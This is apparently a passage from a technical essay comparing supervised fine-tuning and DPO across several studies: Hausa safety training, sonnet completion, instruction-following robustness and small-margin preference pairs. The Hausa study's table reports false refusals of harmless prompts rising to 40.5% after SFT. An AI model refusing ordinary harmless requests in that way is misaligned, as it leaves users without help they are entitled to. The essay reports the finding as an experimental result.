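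The usefulness score may have fallen because SFT trains the model to match the distribution of preferred responses. These came from Cleaned Alpaca, a public dataset, and Llama3-8B-Instruct may well write better answers than that dataset contains, in which case SFT would teach it to write worse ones. DPO only has to make the dataset's answer more likely relative to an answer to the wrong question, and its reference model limits how far the rest of the model's writing changes. This explanation is untested, and the difference in trainable weights may have contributed. The drop also looks much smaller on AlpacaEval 2, where SFT lowered the same model's score by 4.6 points, though the opponent there was weaker.

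In a study of safety training in Hausa, a West African language, DPO rather than SFT seemed to damage the writing. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 10,000 English preference pairs and had people correct 3,000 of them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT on the preferred responses, using either the corrected pairs or all 10,000, and then continued with DPO.

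They tested each model on 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, with Gemini as the judge. Every model, including the untuned one, scored 100% for refusing harmful requests. The untuned model managed this because its Hausa was too poor to be dangerous. The helpfulness and quality scores below range from 0 to 1, with half credit for middling responses:

| Model | False refusals | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Writing quality on harmful prompts |
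|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT, corrected pairs | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| Then DPO | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT, all pairs | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| Then DPO | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse and DPO teaches it when to refuse. A simpler reading is that the DPO stage somehow reversed most of what SFT had taught, since all three scores after DPO are close to those of the untuned model. The sample answers are consistent with this reading. When asked about a local dish made from millet, the SFT models answered in fluent but incorrect Hausa, while the untuned model and both DPO models switched to Chinese.

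Both responses in each pair are in Hausa, so whatever makes a response fluent Hausa largely cancels from φ_w − φ_l. DPO therefore does little to improve the model's Hausa. This explains why the model would not progress, but not why it would return to its starting point, because DPO's reference model should be the SFT model, and moving far from it does not reduce the loss unless it widens the margin. Likelihood displacement could have lowered the probability of fluent Hausa in general.

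The result may also have a technical cause. The SFT stage used LoRA, and much the same result would appear if DPO began without the weights LoRA had added. Measuring the log-probabilities of both responses before and after DPO would help distinguish the two explanations. Until someone does this, the study is weak evidence that pairwise losses harm fluency.

DPO made almost no difference in Feng and Yang's other task, completing Shakespeare's sonnets. They trained GPT-2 on 131 sonnets, gave it the first three lines of others, and measured how closely its continuations matched the originals on a scale from 0 to 100. For DPO, the preferred response was Shakespeare's continuation and the rejected one was the model's own. The score rose by 0.19 with 97 pairs from the sonnets already used for SFT, and by 0.28 with 65 pairs from sonnets that SFT had not used. The SFT model's score varied by about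 as much when only the random seed changed, with a standard deviation of 0.28.

Using up to five rejected continuations for each of the 65 sonnets gave 325 pairs, but the score never rose above its starting value. The extra rejected responses did not make up for the lack of new prompts and new preferred responses.

SFT can clearly improve some kinds of writing if the training examples are close enough to the test. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested whether models obey simple format rules, such as a minimum number of words, when the wording or details of a prompt change slightly. They wrote nine variants of each of 541 prompts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct satisfied 73% of the original prompts, but it satisfied both the original and all nine variants in only 34.8% of cases.

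They then ran SFT on more variants of the same prompts. They took the responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and kept only those that passed an automatic check. After 200 training steps, the score for groups of ten was above 45%. Training for the same number of steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, slightly lowered the score.

The gain of about ten points required no penalty on the responses that failed the check. A program scored what the model wrote, so DPO's advantage in ranking tests did not affect the result. But the training prompts were variants of the test prompts, with only exact duplicates removed, and the training responses came from a much larger model. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for better data than for SFT as a loss. It is consistent with Zhang and Ranganath's Pythia experiment, in which SFT reached roughly its predicted win rate on generated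 responses while weakly regularised DPO fell short.

### Pairs with nearly equal ratings

Many preference datasets contain pairs whose responses are about equally good. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should use SFT for these pairs and DPO for the rest. The "margin" in their title is the difference between the ratings that AI judges gave the two responses, not a difference between log-probabilities. About half of the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback have a rating difference below 1.

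MixDPO is based on an experiment that divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating difference and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. With smaller differences, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was lower, the loss fell more slowly, and the model separated the two responses less well. MixDPO therefore runs DPO on the pairs with larger differences, starting with the largest, and then runs SFT on the preferred responses from the remaining 7,387 pairs, where the ratings differ by less than 0.5. It beat DPO on three benchmarks that use AI judges, with its largest gains in the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

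This suggests that the penalty can do more harm than good when the rejected response is nearly as good as the preferred one. Pang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to likelihood displacement, arguing that similar responses produce unstable gradients. But responses with similar ratings can be very different texts, since two good answers to an open question may share hardly any sentences. Displacement depends on how the model represents the responses, which a rating does not measure.

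Noise in the ratings is another possible cause. If the true rewards of two responses differ by 0.1, a judge under the Bradley-Terry model prefers the better one only 52.5% of the time. At the start of DPO, each such pair pushes the two log-probabilities apart with a strength of 0.5β. Over many pairs, the pushes from right and wrong verdicts mostly cancel, leaving an average push of 0.025β towards the better response. Nearly all of the training effort goes into separating responses that hardly differ in quality. A wrong verdict harms SFT less, because the response it then imitates is almost as good as the other.

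The comparison between the three groups is also confounded, because the groups contain different prompts and a large rating difference often means that the preferred response is unusually good. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the preferred response matters much more than that of the rejected one. Some of the decline that Pang, Zhu and colleagues attribute to close ratings could therefore come from weaker preferred responses.

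The model labelled SFT in the results table is the starting model, which was trained on a different dataset and not on UltraFeedback's preferred responses. The gap between its length-corrected win rate of 3.7% and ordinary DPO's 9.4% therefore does not measure what the penalty adds. A more useful control would be to run the SFT stage of MixDPO on the rejected responses from the closely rated pairs. If that worked equally well, the gain would come from training on more good answers, not from the judges' choice between the two responses in each pair.
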